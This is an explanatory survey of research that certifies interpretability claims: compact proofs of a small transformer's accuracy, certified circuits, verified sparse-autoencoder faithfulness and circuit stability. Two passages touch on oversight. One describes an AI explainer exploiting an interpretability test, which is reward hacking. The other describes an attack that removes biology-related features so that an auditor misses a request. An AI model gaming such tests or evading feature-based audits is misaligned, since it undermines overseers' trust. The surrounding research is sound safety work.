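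One can multiply out everything except the softmax into tables, as in the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues. The attention table holds the attention scores, the copying table shows how attending to a token changes the 64 answer scores, and the direct-path table shows what the last token contributes to those scores without passing through the head. Two smaller tables hold the effects of position.

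These tables show the mechanism. The attention score hardly depends on the last token, and it rises by about 1.24 for each increase of one in the attended number. After the softmax, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The head then copies what it attends to, raising that number's score about 22 above the average score of the others. Entries in the direct-path table are typically about 2.5. Copying fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but only 7^4 = 2,401 sequences contain nothing larger.

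In a sequence such as (12, 50, 31, 20), nearly all the attention goes to 50, so the small terms don't matter. In (49, 49, 50, 49), with the average figures above, 50 gets 53% of the attention and the three 49s share 47%. The head's output for 50 is then only about 1.5 points higher than for 49, and a direct-path term of typical size could reverse that. The model may well answer correctly, but proving that it does requires some information about the small terms.

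### The two parts of a proof

Each theorem states that the model's average accuracy over all sequences is at least b. The proof consists of a computation C, which takes the model's weights and returns a number, and an argument Q, which shows that for any weights this number is no greater than the true accuracy. Running C on a particular model gives b. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross explained that C is an ordinary program and Q is a pen-and-paper proof, although one could write both in a proof assistant, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

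Because Q covers all weights, the same proof applies to all 151 models, and the researchers' interpretation of the model is never a premise. They use the interpretation only to design C. If they expect the head to copy tokens and it doesn't, C returns a low number, but the theorem is still true.

Q is short compared with the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in C. Time spent studying the model or searching for a good C doesn't count. They also leave out a bound on rounding error, which a complete certificate would need because Q is about real numbers.

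### Brute force and the cubic proof

The brute-force strategy, which runs the model on every sequence, takes about 2^47 (roughly 10^14) operations. It uses no knowledge of the mechanism, and each additional input token multiplies the number of sequences by 64.

The cubic proof is so called because its cost grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It only checks sequences with at most three distinct tokens, namely the maximum, the last token and one other. To see why this is enough, ignore position and the direct path for now, and pick one wrong answer. Each token in the sequence has an attention weight w and a value s, which is how much attending to it favours the wrong answer over the right one. The head's overall preference for the wrong answer is the weighted average

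Σ w·s / Σ w,

and the right answer wins if this is negative.

Take the sequence (10, 9, 8, 10) and the wrong answer 9. Suppose that each 10 has weight 10 and value −20, the 9 has weight 3 and value 20, and the 8 has weight 1 and value 0. We can compare this sequence with two simpler ones, in which the middle tokens are the same:

| Sequence | Sum of w·s | Sum of w | Preference for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
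| (10, 9, 9, 10) | −280 | 26 | −10.8 |
| (10, 8, 8, 10) | −400 | 22 | −18.2 |
| (10, 9, 8, 10) | −340 | 24 | −14.2 |

Each sum in the last row is the average of the two above it. If we average the numerators and the denominators of two fractions with positive denominators, the new fraction lies between the old ones. So if the model gets both simpler sequences right, it must get the mixed one right too. Gross and colleagues call this property convexity, and prove a version that also covers the effects of position by considering the worst order of the tokens.

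C then checks only about 180,000 combinations of maximum, last token, third token and number of copies, and it computes the tables once and reuses them. The total is about 2^25 operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than brute force, and the average bound is 0.953.

The brute-force count shows that the missing 4.6 percentage points are almost entirely sequences that the models get right. The cubic proof fails to cover them because it combines the worst order, the worst effect of position and the worst effect of the direct path, which need not occur together. Gross told Filan that the only insight needed for this proof is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, with everything else treated as error.

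The savings in computation grow with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which they estimate is roughly 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average accuracy bound of 0.884. The models' true accuracy is probably about 0.995, though for sequences this long that figure is estimated by sampling.

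### Sub-cubic proofs

C can run in less than cubic time only if it doesn't check every combination of three tokens. Gross and colleagues therefore group all tokens that are at least some gap below the maximum. C represents the group by an imaginary token that draws as much attention as the group's most distracting token and favours wrong answers as much as its worst-copied token, even if these are different tokens. If the right answer still scores highest with this imaginary token, it also scores highest with any tokens from the group.

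The proof counts a sequence as an error if any smaller token is closer to the maximum than the required gap. If that gap were always 5, about 23% of sequences would count as errors, which alone would cap the accuracy bound at 0.77. The gap can vary with the maximum, the last token and the number of smaller tokens, so fewer sequences are counted as errors.

C also has to add up terms that share a variable without trying all combinations. Suppose we want the minimum of r(x, y) + s(y, z) but can only loop over two variables at a time. Let x, y and z each take two values, as follows:

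| | r(x, y) | s(y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 or 11 | −9 or −11 |
| y = 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 or −1 |

The true minimum is −1. Adding the separate minima gives 0 − 11 = −11, a valid lower bound but a poor one, because it uses y = 2 in r and y = 1 in s. Interval arithmetic had the same problem on the two-input example g, where x2 appeared in two terms.

The "mean+diff" trick moves the average of s for each y into the first term. These averages are −10 for y = 1 and 0 for y = 2, so the first term becomes 0 or 1 in both rows, with minimum 0. The remainder of s is 1 or −1, with minimum −1. The bound is now −1, which is exact here, and computing it still never requires looping over three variables at once. The trick works well when s depends mainly on y, which is the kind of thing one learns by interpreting the model. It can make the bound worse if s varies a lot with z.

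The best-known fact about the mechanism is that attention depends mainly on the size of the attended token. This can shorten the proof further, because it makes the attention table close to rank one. The table's largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so the table is approximately a column of 64 numbers times a row of 64 numbers. The column is nearly constant, because the last token hardly matters, and the row rises with the size of the attended token.

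The leftover after subtracting the rank-one part is small but not zero, so C must bound its effect. Only differences within a row matter, because adding the same amount to every score changes neither the softmax nor the highest-scoring answer. Suppose a leftover row is 0.5 times (100, 101), which is (50, 50.5). Its entries differ by only 0.5, but knowing only that neither exceeds 50.5 in size would leave room for a difference of 101. Gross and colleagues' "max row-diff" trick tracks the differences through a matrix product without computing it.

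These are the average results for the main strategies. The last column is explained below.

| Strategy | Proven accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.999 | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention table | 0.675 | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank attention table, singular values only | 0.284 | 2^22 | 2^12 |
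| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank direct path, singular values only | 0.000003 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Attention table never multiplied out | 0.316 | 2^21 | 2^12 |
| Attention and direct-path tables never multiplied out | 0.283 | 2^21 | 2^13 |

The choice of trick can matter more than the amount of computation. Mean+diff doubles the sub-cubic bound while using about as much computation. When C bounds the direct path's leftover from the leftover's singular values alone, it can certify only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, presumably ones such as (9, 9, 9, 9), where attention makes no difference because all the tokens are the same.

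The bound of 0.283 is weak but not worthless. Running the model on some of the inputs and counting the correct answers always proves a partial bound, and half the inputs give a bound of about 0.5. But 2^21 operations are fewer than brute force needs for a single sequence.

The computation required doesn't fall any further in the lower rows of the table, although Gross and colleagues describe those proofs as more compact. By this they mean that the computation grows more slowly with the size of the model. Here the model's vocabulary (64) is only twice its width (32), so avoiding a multiplication of large matrices saves little computation. All the sub-cubic strategies also still multiply out the copying table, which Gross and colleagues could not find a way to bound with less computation. At this size, the measured trade-off is mainly among brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs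 as a group.

### Proof as pessimal ablation

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts of the model to whatever values hurt performance most, rather than to zeros or averages. If the model still gives the right answer, the unexplained parts can't matter.

The two kinds of ablation can give very different results for the same part. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so by the usual standard that effect plays no role. Gross also told Filan that he thought replacing the attention table with its rank-one part slightly improved the model. A proof that uses this rank-one approximation, however, has to allow for the possibility that the part left out favors the wrong answer on every sequence at once. With the max row-diff trick, the average bound is 0.675, slightly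 below the 0.702 for the sub-cubic proof that uses the full table. Bounding the part left out by its singular values alone gives an average bound of only 0.284.

The low bound is consistent with the ablation result. Zero ablation measures what happens when the leftover is removed, while the proof covers anything the leftover might do within the limits C establishes. If those limits are loose, the bound will be low even when the explanation is nearly perfect. So we can't tell from a low bound alone whether the explanation is bad or the error analysis is too loose.

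Setting the unexplained parts to their worst values separately for each input would take as long as brute force, so C works with groups of inputs and imaginary worst-case tokens. The grouping saves computation, but it introduces combinations of worst-case values that no real sequence has.

### How small errors compound

The attention table is the product of four matrices: an embedding matrix, the query matrix, the key matrix and another embedding matrix. To avoid multiplying them out, the shortest proofs approximate each matrix by something simple plus a small leftover, then bound how much the leftovers could change the product. The leftovers look random, and their effects mostly cancel in the actual product, but this is hard to prove without computing it.

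If we multiply four matrices whose entries are all 1 or −1, with inner dimensions of 32, each entry of the product is a sum of 32^3 = 32,768 terms, each 1 or −1. If the signs are random, the sum is typically about 181 in size, the square root of the number of terms. If we know only the size of the matrix entries, the best upper bound we can prove on the size of the sum is 32,768, which is 181 times the typical size. Each additional matrix multiplies this factor by the square root of 32, or about 5.7.

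Similarly, when Gross and colleagues approximated the embedding, query and key matrices of the real model separately, their bound on the error in the attention table was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound was trivial. Tracking row differences more carefully recovered some of the lost tightness, so the strategies that never multiply out the attention table reach an accuracy bound of about 0.3.

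They call this compounding structureless noise. It is hard to deal with because showing that the leftovers do nothing requires ruling out every pattern that could make them add up, whereas one can explain why the model attends to large numbers by pointing to the pattern responsible. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows, where a full account would have to show how growth works and that nothing in the body acts like a poison.

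Gross's simplest mathematical example is a set of random vectors in a space of many dimensions. Almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular, but the obvious way to confirm this is to check every pair, and 1,000 vectors have 499,500 pairs. He says a much faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless the vectors are chosen systematically.

In this model, one can multiply out the matrices, which Gross considers computationally feasible even for a large language model. This fails when nonlinear steps separate the matrices, because there is then no single product to compute. One would have to consider every way the nonlinear steps could behave, which could take as long as running the model on every input.

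### Whether short proofs require understanding

Gross and colleagues argue that short proofs both require and provide mechanistic understanding. In the abstract they write that shorter proofs "seem" to do so, but in the introduction they state it as a finding. In the interview Gross went further and called finding proofs of reasonable size "understanding-complete", meaning that one can't do it without understanding the model.

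To test this, they measured understanding by unexplained dimensionality, the number of free quantities still needed to describe the model's behaviour once we grant the structure that the proof uses. A brute-force proof uses no structure, so the model could be any table of 64 scores for each of 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 numbers. For the cubic proof, the three 64 × 64 tables and the two 64 × 4 tables are enough, and they hold 12,800 numbers, or about 2^14.

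Across the strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The correlation is partly by construction, since both quantities depend on how much C has to enumerate, and it is weak among the shortest proofs. The low-rank attention strategy leaves about half as many dimensions unexplained as the basic sub-cubic one, but takes about twice as many operations.

Comparing models depends less on how the proofs were designed. Some of the 151 attention tables are closer to rank one than others, and the rank-one description is more faithful to those. With the strategy held fixed, models with such tables tended to get tighter bounds. For the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. Some relationship was expected because C uses the size of the leftover, but the result still supports using the tightness of a bound as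 a measure of faithfulness.

If we pool all the strategies, the trend reverses, and more understanding is associated with worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox. Strategies that use more understanding also compress the model more, and compression loses information. A fair comparison therefore has to hold proof length fixed.

The shortening attempts that failed are also evidence. The copying table was the one part that Gross and colleagues could not check with less computation, and they say they don't understand how the weights implement copying in so few dimensions. Gross likewise reported that whenever he got stuck shortening the proof for the modular-addition network discussed earlier, he found on closer inspection that he had not understood something.

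This shows that a lack of understanding coincided with the lack of a short proof, but not that no short proof exists. A general-purpose trick might shorten a proof without revealing much about the mechanism, and the step to cubic time already required very little understanding. The claim that short proofs provide understanding has even less support. Gross and colleagues give one example, in which replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row hardly changed the bound, which implies that the direct path barely depends on the last token. But they also write that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights.

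An automated search could also produce a short proof without anyone understanding it. Filan raised this possibility, and Gross replied that such a proof would at least establish that a short explanation exists. The remaining problem would be to translate it into terms people can follow.

### Objections and later work

These are toy models on a toy task, with no MLP layers. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose the simplest case to find out whether one can reason formally about a model more efficiently than by brute force. By 2025, Gross could cite work on two further tasks. The first was modular addition, where the certified bound covered an idealized MLP layer. The second was group operations, in which networks learn to combine symmetries such as rotations and reflections, studied by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross.

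Gross describes the group-operations proof as starting from an idealized network for which a symmetry argument guarantees the right answer by some margin. The proof then bounds the difference between that network and the real one, which takes nearly all the computation. The same techniques for bounding matrix errors worked for finding the maximum and for both of the other tasks, though he had expected them to be specific to the maximum. The idealized network has to be worked out afresh for each task.

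Another objection is that the worst case may never occur. Filan asked why one shouldn't compute a random sample of the matrix product's entries and conclude that the rest are probably small. Gross thought this was promising and said he had been looking for someone to work on it, but he hadn't settled the details. One difficulty is that the same matrices appear in several paths through the network, so errors in different paths may not be independent. He also suggested proving what one can about the structured parts and using heuristic estimates for the rest. Another option is to fine-tune the network to suppress the leftover parts that do nothing.

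He gave two reasons for still wanting proofs. First, they cover rare inputs that a random sample would miss. Because C bounds each group of sequences separately, one can also give some groups more weight and get a valid bound for a different distribution, though it may be much lower. Second, in automated interpretability, an AI system rewarded for explanations that pass a test may find ones that exploit the test. For example, under causal scrubbing, which randomizes whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant, "the whole network" is a perfect explanation. Taking proof length into account rules this out, because the corresponding proof is brute force and therefore long.

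In 2025, Gross was advising a project on language models that used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all layers at once. The project's approach is to calculate what the model's loss would be if the crosscoder's features described the model perfectly, and then bound the error in that description. Bounding the error for each feature and for each pair of features that might interact would avoid running the model on every input, and would take about as many runs as there are pairs.

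The project was four weeks old, and Gross had not yet worked out whether this calculation would take less compute than running the model on the whole dataset. He expected that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous. He hoped the calculation would rank the feature interactions by how much error they would add to a proof, which would show where the explanation was incomplete.

Gross does not expect compact proofs about large models in their deployed form, except ones that run the model on nearly all the data and merge only almost identical cases, such as two capitalizations of the same word. He thinks most of today's more complicated interpretations would make the bound useless. He sees no fundamental obstacle to compact proofs when the stakes are high enough for developers to retrain a model to fit a partial explanation of it, but he expects this to be very difficult.

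## Proving that a subgraph agrees with the whole network

A proof about the two-input example g holds in any network that contains g, so it cannot show that a particular network relies on g. Hadad and colleagues describe a small network that illustrates the problem. It has one input x and three hidden units, and it outputs

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x.

For x between 0 and 1, the first unit's output equals the network's output. The second unit subtracts the same amount, and the third adds it back. We could say that the second unit cancels the first, so the output comes from the third, or that it cancels the third, so the output comes from the first. Knowing exactly what each unit computes doesn't settle which description is right.

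One can prove the weaker claim that the subgraph's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's for every input in a region.

### Input-robust and patching-robust circuits

Suppose a network contains g and one other unit, u = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), and outputs g + 0.4·u. If we take g as the circuit and replace u with zero, the circuit's output differs from the network's by 0.4·u. At the input (0.75, 0.7), u is already zero, so the outputs are equal. But if each input can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, the possible inputs form a box around that point. At the corner (0.85, 0.8), u is 0.15 and the outputs differ by 0.06. With a tolerance of 0.05, the circuit passes a test at the centre of the box but fails at this corner.

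Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust if the difference stays within the tolerance throughout a region while the rest of the network stays fixed at one set of values α. Their regions are small boxes around a few chosen images, in which every pixel can change by up to a stated radius.

A circuit is called patching-robust if its agreement with the full network survives changes in α. The circuit's own input stays fixed, and α ranges over all the values that the other components take when the full network runs on inputs from the region. In the example, g's input stays at (0.75, 0.7) while u takes any value from 0 to 0.15. The largest difference is again 0.06, because u is added directly to the output. In a deeper network, the patched values pass through later parts of the circuit, so the two tests can give different results. Patching-robustness is a response to the complaint that zero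 is an arbitrary replacement value, which a component may never take in normal use.

An ordinary verifier handles one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and the circuit into a single network. For input-robustness, they place the full network beside a copy of the circuit whose missing components are fixed at α, and feed both the same input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs, as it would when testing any two networks for equivalence.

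For patching-robustness, the full network receives an input z that varies over the region, while the circuit's half receives the fixed input x. Extra connections copy the activations of the full network's non-circuit components into the circuit's half, and the verifier compares the circuit's output with the network's known output on x. A version with three branches certifies both properties at once.

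### Sampled and certified circuits compared

Hadad and colleagues find circuits by removing components one at a time, as the algorithm by Conmy and colleagues does, but they vary the test that each removal must pass. The sampling version compares the circuit with the network on three images of the same class. The certified version requires the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the two agree throughout the boxes around those images. The table gives averages over at least 100 circuits per dataset, with missing components set to zero. The last column is the share of sampled circuits that later proved to be input-robust.

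| Dataset | Components | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Time, sampled | Time, certified | Sampled circuits that are robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% |

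All the certified circuits are robust, since the procedure removes a component only after a proof succeeds. In the experiment, robustness required few extra components. On MNIST, the certified circuits contain about three more neurons than the sampled circuits and include nearly all of the sampled circuits' neurons.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because the sampling version tests only the three images themselves when it could also test perturbed copies with little extra computation. A search for bad perturbations at each step would probably have produced more robust circuits, though without a guarantee. Each certificate applies only to the neighbourhoods of three particular images, which on MNIST allow a change of only 0.01 per pixel, so the phrase "a circuit for the digit 7" might suggest more than was proved.

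Certifying a circuit over a larger neighbourhood soon requires keeping most of the network. At a radius of 0.05, none of the sampled MNIST circuits is robust, and the certified ones keep an average of 28.75 of the 34 neurons, or about 85%. The result is valid, but it explains little because so much of the network remains in the circuit.

The size of the circuit also depends on what counts as agreement. For the MNIST figures in the table, the circuit's score for the correct digit had to be within 2.0 of the network's. A circuit can meet this condition and still choose a different digit, because the condition ignores the other nine scores. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct digit to stay ahead of the runner-up by half its original margin, the certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons, and 73.0% of the sampled circuits were robust. When they required all ten scores to stay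 within 4.0, the certified circuits averaged 28.1 neurons, and 6.0% of the sampled circuits were robust.

For patching-robustness, the baselines replace missing components with zeros or with their averages over training images.

| Dataset | Zero patching: size, robust | Mean patching: size, robust | Certified: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0, 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6, 5,409 s |
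| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3, 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4, 176 s |

These robustness rates exclude cases in which the verifier ran out of time on a baseline circuit (12% of cases for MNIST and 31% for CIFAR-10). The true rates for CIFAR-10 could therefore be quite different.

The certified MNIST circuits are smaller than the others, even though they pass a stricter test, because inputs close to the reference image produce activations close to the normal ones. Patching with these activations disturbs the network less than patching with zeros, so more components can be removed. At a radius of 0.005, the certified circuits shrink to 11.3 neurons. At a radius of zero, the patched values would equal the normal ones and every circuit would pass, even an empty one. In one run of a later experiment, which required both kinds of robustness, the procedure removed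 every component. A small patching-robust circuit is therefore informative only if the region is large enough for the other components' activations to vary substantially.

### Four notions of minimality

People usually want a circuit to be as small as possible, but this can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues define four notions of minimality, taking the weakest from Adolfi and colleagues, and illustrate them with a network whose inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. It has six components:

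v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0.

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network combines all six components by XOR. Since XORing a value with itself gives 0, v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, so the output is x2. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x2 on every input when the missing components are set to zero.

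| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5, v6} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one of its components breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of its components breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

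The full network is quasi-minimal because it needs v1, but it is not locally minimal because v6 does nothing. The first five components form a circuit that is both quasi-minimal and locally minimal, although Hadad and colleagues use it as their example of one that is only quasi-minimal. Removing any one of the five changes the output; removing v2, for instance, leaves x1 ⊕ x2.

A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary components, as {v1, v2, v3} shows. Each component seems necessary when we remove it alone, but we can remove v2 and v3 together. A procedure that removes one component at a time never tests that removal. It also fails on the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where removing any single unit changes the output. The procedure therefore returns the whole network, even though the third unit alone gives the same output.

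This problem disappears if the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. The XOR test isn't monotone, because {v1} passes and {v1, v2} fails. With a monotone test, a single pass through the components yields a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the procedure kept a component c because the test failed without it. If a faithful circuit inside the final one lacked c, we could add components to it to get the circuit that failed, but by monotonicity that circuit would have passed. So every faithful circuit inside the final one contains c and, by the same argument, every other component the procedure kept.

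Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both input-robustness and patching-robustness gives a monotone test under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, which is easy to arrange. The activations must also be "closed under concatenation", meaning that if we combine some components' activations from one input with other components' activations from another, a single input in the region must produce that combination.

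The second condition is very strong. In a plain layered network, the first layer's activations determine the second's. If we combine the first layer's activations on one input with the second layer's on another, no input will produce that combination, unless the second layer is constant over the region. The MNIST network has two hidden layers, so the theorem doesn't seem to apply to it. Its circuits are still certified as faithful, but a single pass of removals does not prove them subset-minimal.

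Monotonicity also gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes the full network fail the test. Because the test is monotone, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if {a}, {b, c} and {b, d} are blocking sets, every faithful circuit has at least two components, and the smallest candidate is {a, b}. If a verifier then proves that {a, b} is faithful, it is the smallest faithful circuit.

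Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons in the MNIST network for each of 50 images, which can take 6,579 verifier queries per image. None of the circuits was smaller than its lower bound, and some matched it. However, the lower bound relies on the same monotonicity condition.

### Certifying the stand-ins for a language model's layers

Individual neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers often analyze a stand-in for the model. This may be a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activations, or a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Both do this through a few active features. Researchers label the features and look for circuits among them. Their findings apply to the model only if the stand-in agrees with it.

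Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify this agreement. They call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activation vectors if no coordinate differs by more than δ for any vector in the set. For an autoencoder the condition is

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in the set,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. For a transcoder, the difference is between its output and the MLP layer's.

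The set is a box meant to cover ways of rephrasing a sentence. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff chose a target word, replaced earlier words with synonyms or had a language model rephrase the text, and ran each version through the model. They bounded the box by the range of each activation coordinate at the target word. A verifier then searched for the smallest δ it could prove for the whole box, while an attack searched the box for the largest difference it could find. The true worst case lies between these two numbers.

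The autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, many more than the 768 coordinates of the activation vector, but only one nonlinear step. For each feature, the verifier replaces this step over the box with a straight line and an error interval. The autoencoder then reduces to a 768 × 768 matrix plus a bounded error. If the autoencoder reconstructed its input perfectly, this matrix would be the identity, so the verifier subtracts the identity before computing any bounds. This cancels what the two matrices share, as in the comparison of g with g′. The verifier took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

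For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the typical certified δ was below 1. Ladner and Althoff report that rephrasing a sentence can change the model's own activations by about as much. The gap grows in later layers, where they say the stand-ins are arguably too inaccurate to interpret. Loose bounds can't fully explain this growth, because the differences the attack finds also grow. Transcoders generally have larger gaps than autoencoders because they must imitate a computation rather than copy a vector.

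The method also works on a larger stand-in, the autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 131,072 features and keeps only the 32 strongest. At layer 1, when one word was replaced by a synonym, the attack found a median difference of 0.055 and the verifier certified a bound of 0.225. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the attack found 0.187 and the verifier certified 1.935. The verifier had to allow for nearly all possibilities in the rephrased case because it could not determine whether almost any given feature would be among the 32.

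#### Retraining the stand-in

Ladner and Althoff lowered the certified gap by about 90% by fine-tuning GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the error set that the verifier computes. The number of active features on an unmodified sentence fell from 74.4 to 13.9, so the autoencoder did not become more faithful by using more features.

The improvement depends on the size of the box. In a separate experiment, Ladner and Althoff gave every sentence a box of the same radius and compared the original autoencoder with one retrained on activation vectors found by attacks and another retrained with the penalty from the verifier. The table gives the median certified δ.

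| Radius of the box | Original | Trained on attacks | Trained with the verifier's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 174.0 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

In the smallest box, the retrained versions are worse because they reconstruct unmodified sentences less accurately. In the largest box, all the bounds are far too weak to be useful. The boxes built from rephrased sentences at this layer had a median radius of 0.69. Even after retraining, the median certified gap on those boxes was about 50.

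A small gap does not guarantee that the same features stay active when the input changes, so Ladner and Althoff also count how many of the 20 strongest features are guaranteed to stay in the top 20 for every input in the box. The verifier computes a range for each feature, and a feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its minimum. Only 2 or 3 of the 20 met this condition, even after retraining.

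Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2, which changes its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym substitutions. If the model's computation changes, a faithful stand-in should change too. But the count is also pessimistic, because it is calculated as if every competing feature could reach its maximum at once, and there may be no single activation vector for which they all do.

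#### What the boxes contain

Ladner and Althoff build each layer's box from recorded activations, rather than proving where the activations for a given set of sentences must lie. A new rephrasing of a sentence may therefore produce activations outside the box, where the certificate doesn't apply.

The boxes let each coordinate vary independently, so they also contain many vectors that no sentence produces. This affects the most striking example, which uses Gemma 2 2B and the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." The set of allowed inputs came from substitutions such as "somebody" for "someone". In this set, the attack found a vector for which all four biology-related features disappeared from the top eight. An auditor who relied on those features would miss the request, but Ladner and Althoff do not give a sentence that produces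 this vector. The attack proves that the certificate cannot hold for the whole set, but it is weaker evidence about what real users could do.

Ladner and Althoff propose to close the first gap by verifying one block of the model at a time. If every possible output of one block lies inside the box for the next block, they can chain the proofs from the first layer to the last. The boxes are currently too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging them would weaken the bounds on the stand-ins, so Ladner and Althoff expect developers may have to retrain the model as well.

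### Stability when the dataset changes

A circuit also depends on the examples used to find it. If replacing a few prompts with equivalent ones produces a different circuit, the original may reflect those prompts more than the behaviour. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify that a circuit is stable under such changes. Their guarantee applies to the discovery procedure, not to the circuit's agreement with the network.

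Their method works with any discovery algorithm. It deletes each example from the dataset with some probability p, runs the algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component is "certified in" if the algorithm includes it with a probability above a threshold τ, and "certified out" if the algorithm excludes it with a probability above τ. Otherwise the method abstains, and the component stays out of the circuit. The guarantee covers any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is

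log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

This formula follows from the chance that the method deletes every changed example. It deletes one new example with probability p, and the run is then no different from one on the original dataset. After r edits, it deletes all the changed examples with probability pʳ, so the edits can lower the chance of including a component by at most 1 − pʳ. If that chance was originally above τ, it stays above ½ as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ.

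For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. If the algorithm includes a component in 96% of runs, and someone adds an image that always makes the algorithm drop it, the new rate is 0.6 × 96%, or 57.6%. That is still a majority but falls below the 95% threshold, so the method would now abstain and leave the component out. Anani and colleagues state that the decision cannot change, but the formula appears to guarantee only that a component cannot go from "certified in" to "certified out" or the reverse. The certificate is also statistical, because the method estimates the inclusion rates from random runs, and Anani and colleagues give it a confidence of 99.9%.

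The certified circuits are also smaller than those the same algorithms find without certification. In GPT-2 small, both kinds of circuit were 100% accurate at completing a sentence with the right name, but the certified circuit used 12.9% of the network's edges and the uncertified one used 30%. In the image classifier ResNet-101, certified circuits kept 34% of the components and reached 95% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, while uncertified ones kept 70% and reached 83%.

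The full classifier's accuracy on these photographs is 78%. On ImageNet-A, a harder collection, its accuracy is 7%, while the certified circuits reach 94%. Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that certification removes components that respond to misleading cues, such as the hands and wrists in photographs of watches. But they test each circuit only on images of the class it was built for, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would be right about every crocodile. And a circuit that is right on 94% of images where the network is right on 7% must disagree with the network on at least 87% of them. These circuits may describe well which components respond reliably to crocodiles, but they don't reproduce what the network does.

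Stability is easier to certify than agreement with the network because the method doesn't require analyzing the weights. With stored intermediate results, certification took about 2.4 times as long as one run of the discovery algorithm, and with larger datasets the guarantee covered up to 59 edits. But an algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable, so faithfulness needs separate evidence.

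### When several circuits agree equally well

Several explanations can remain possible even after a subgraph is proven to agree with the network on every input. The XOR network has six components, and 16 of their 64 subsets match it by outputting x2 on every input. Five of the 16 are subset-minimal, and these five use two different algorithms. {v1} copies x2, while the other four combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5 to compute x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2), which also equals x2.

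Patching does not distinguish between the 16 circuits. Suppose we give the components missing from a circuit the values they would have on some other input. On that input, the whole network and the circuit output the same number, so the missing components must XOR to zero. They therefore never affect the result, and every circuit passes.

A stricter test takes each missing component's value from a different input. Then v2 and v3 no longer cancel when both are missing, and only two circuits pass: the full network and the one that leaves out v6. This test is monotone and gives a unique minimal circuit, but that circuit contains five of the six components, so most of the simplification is lost.

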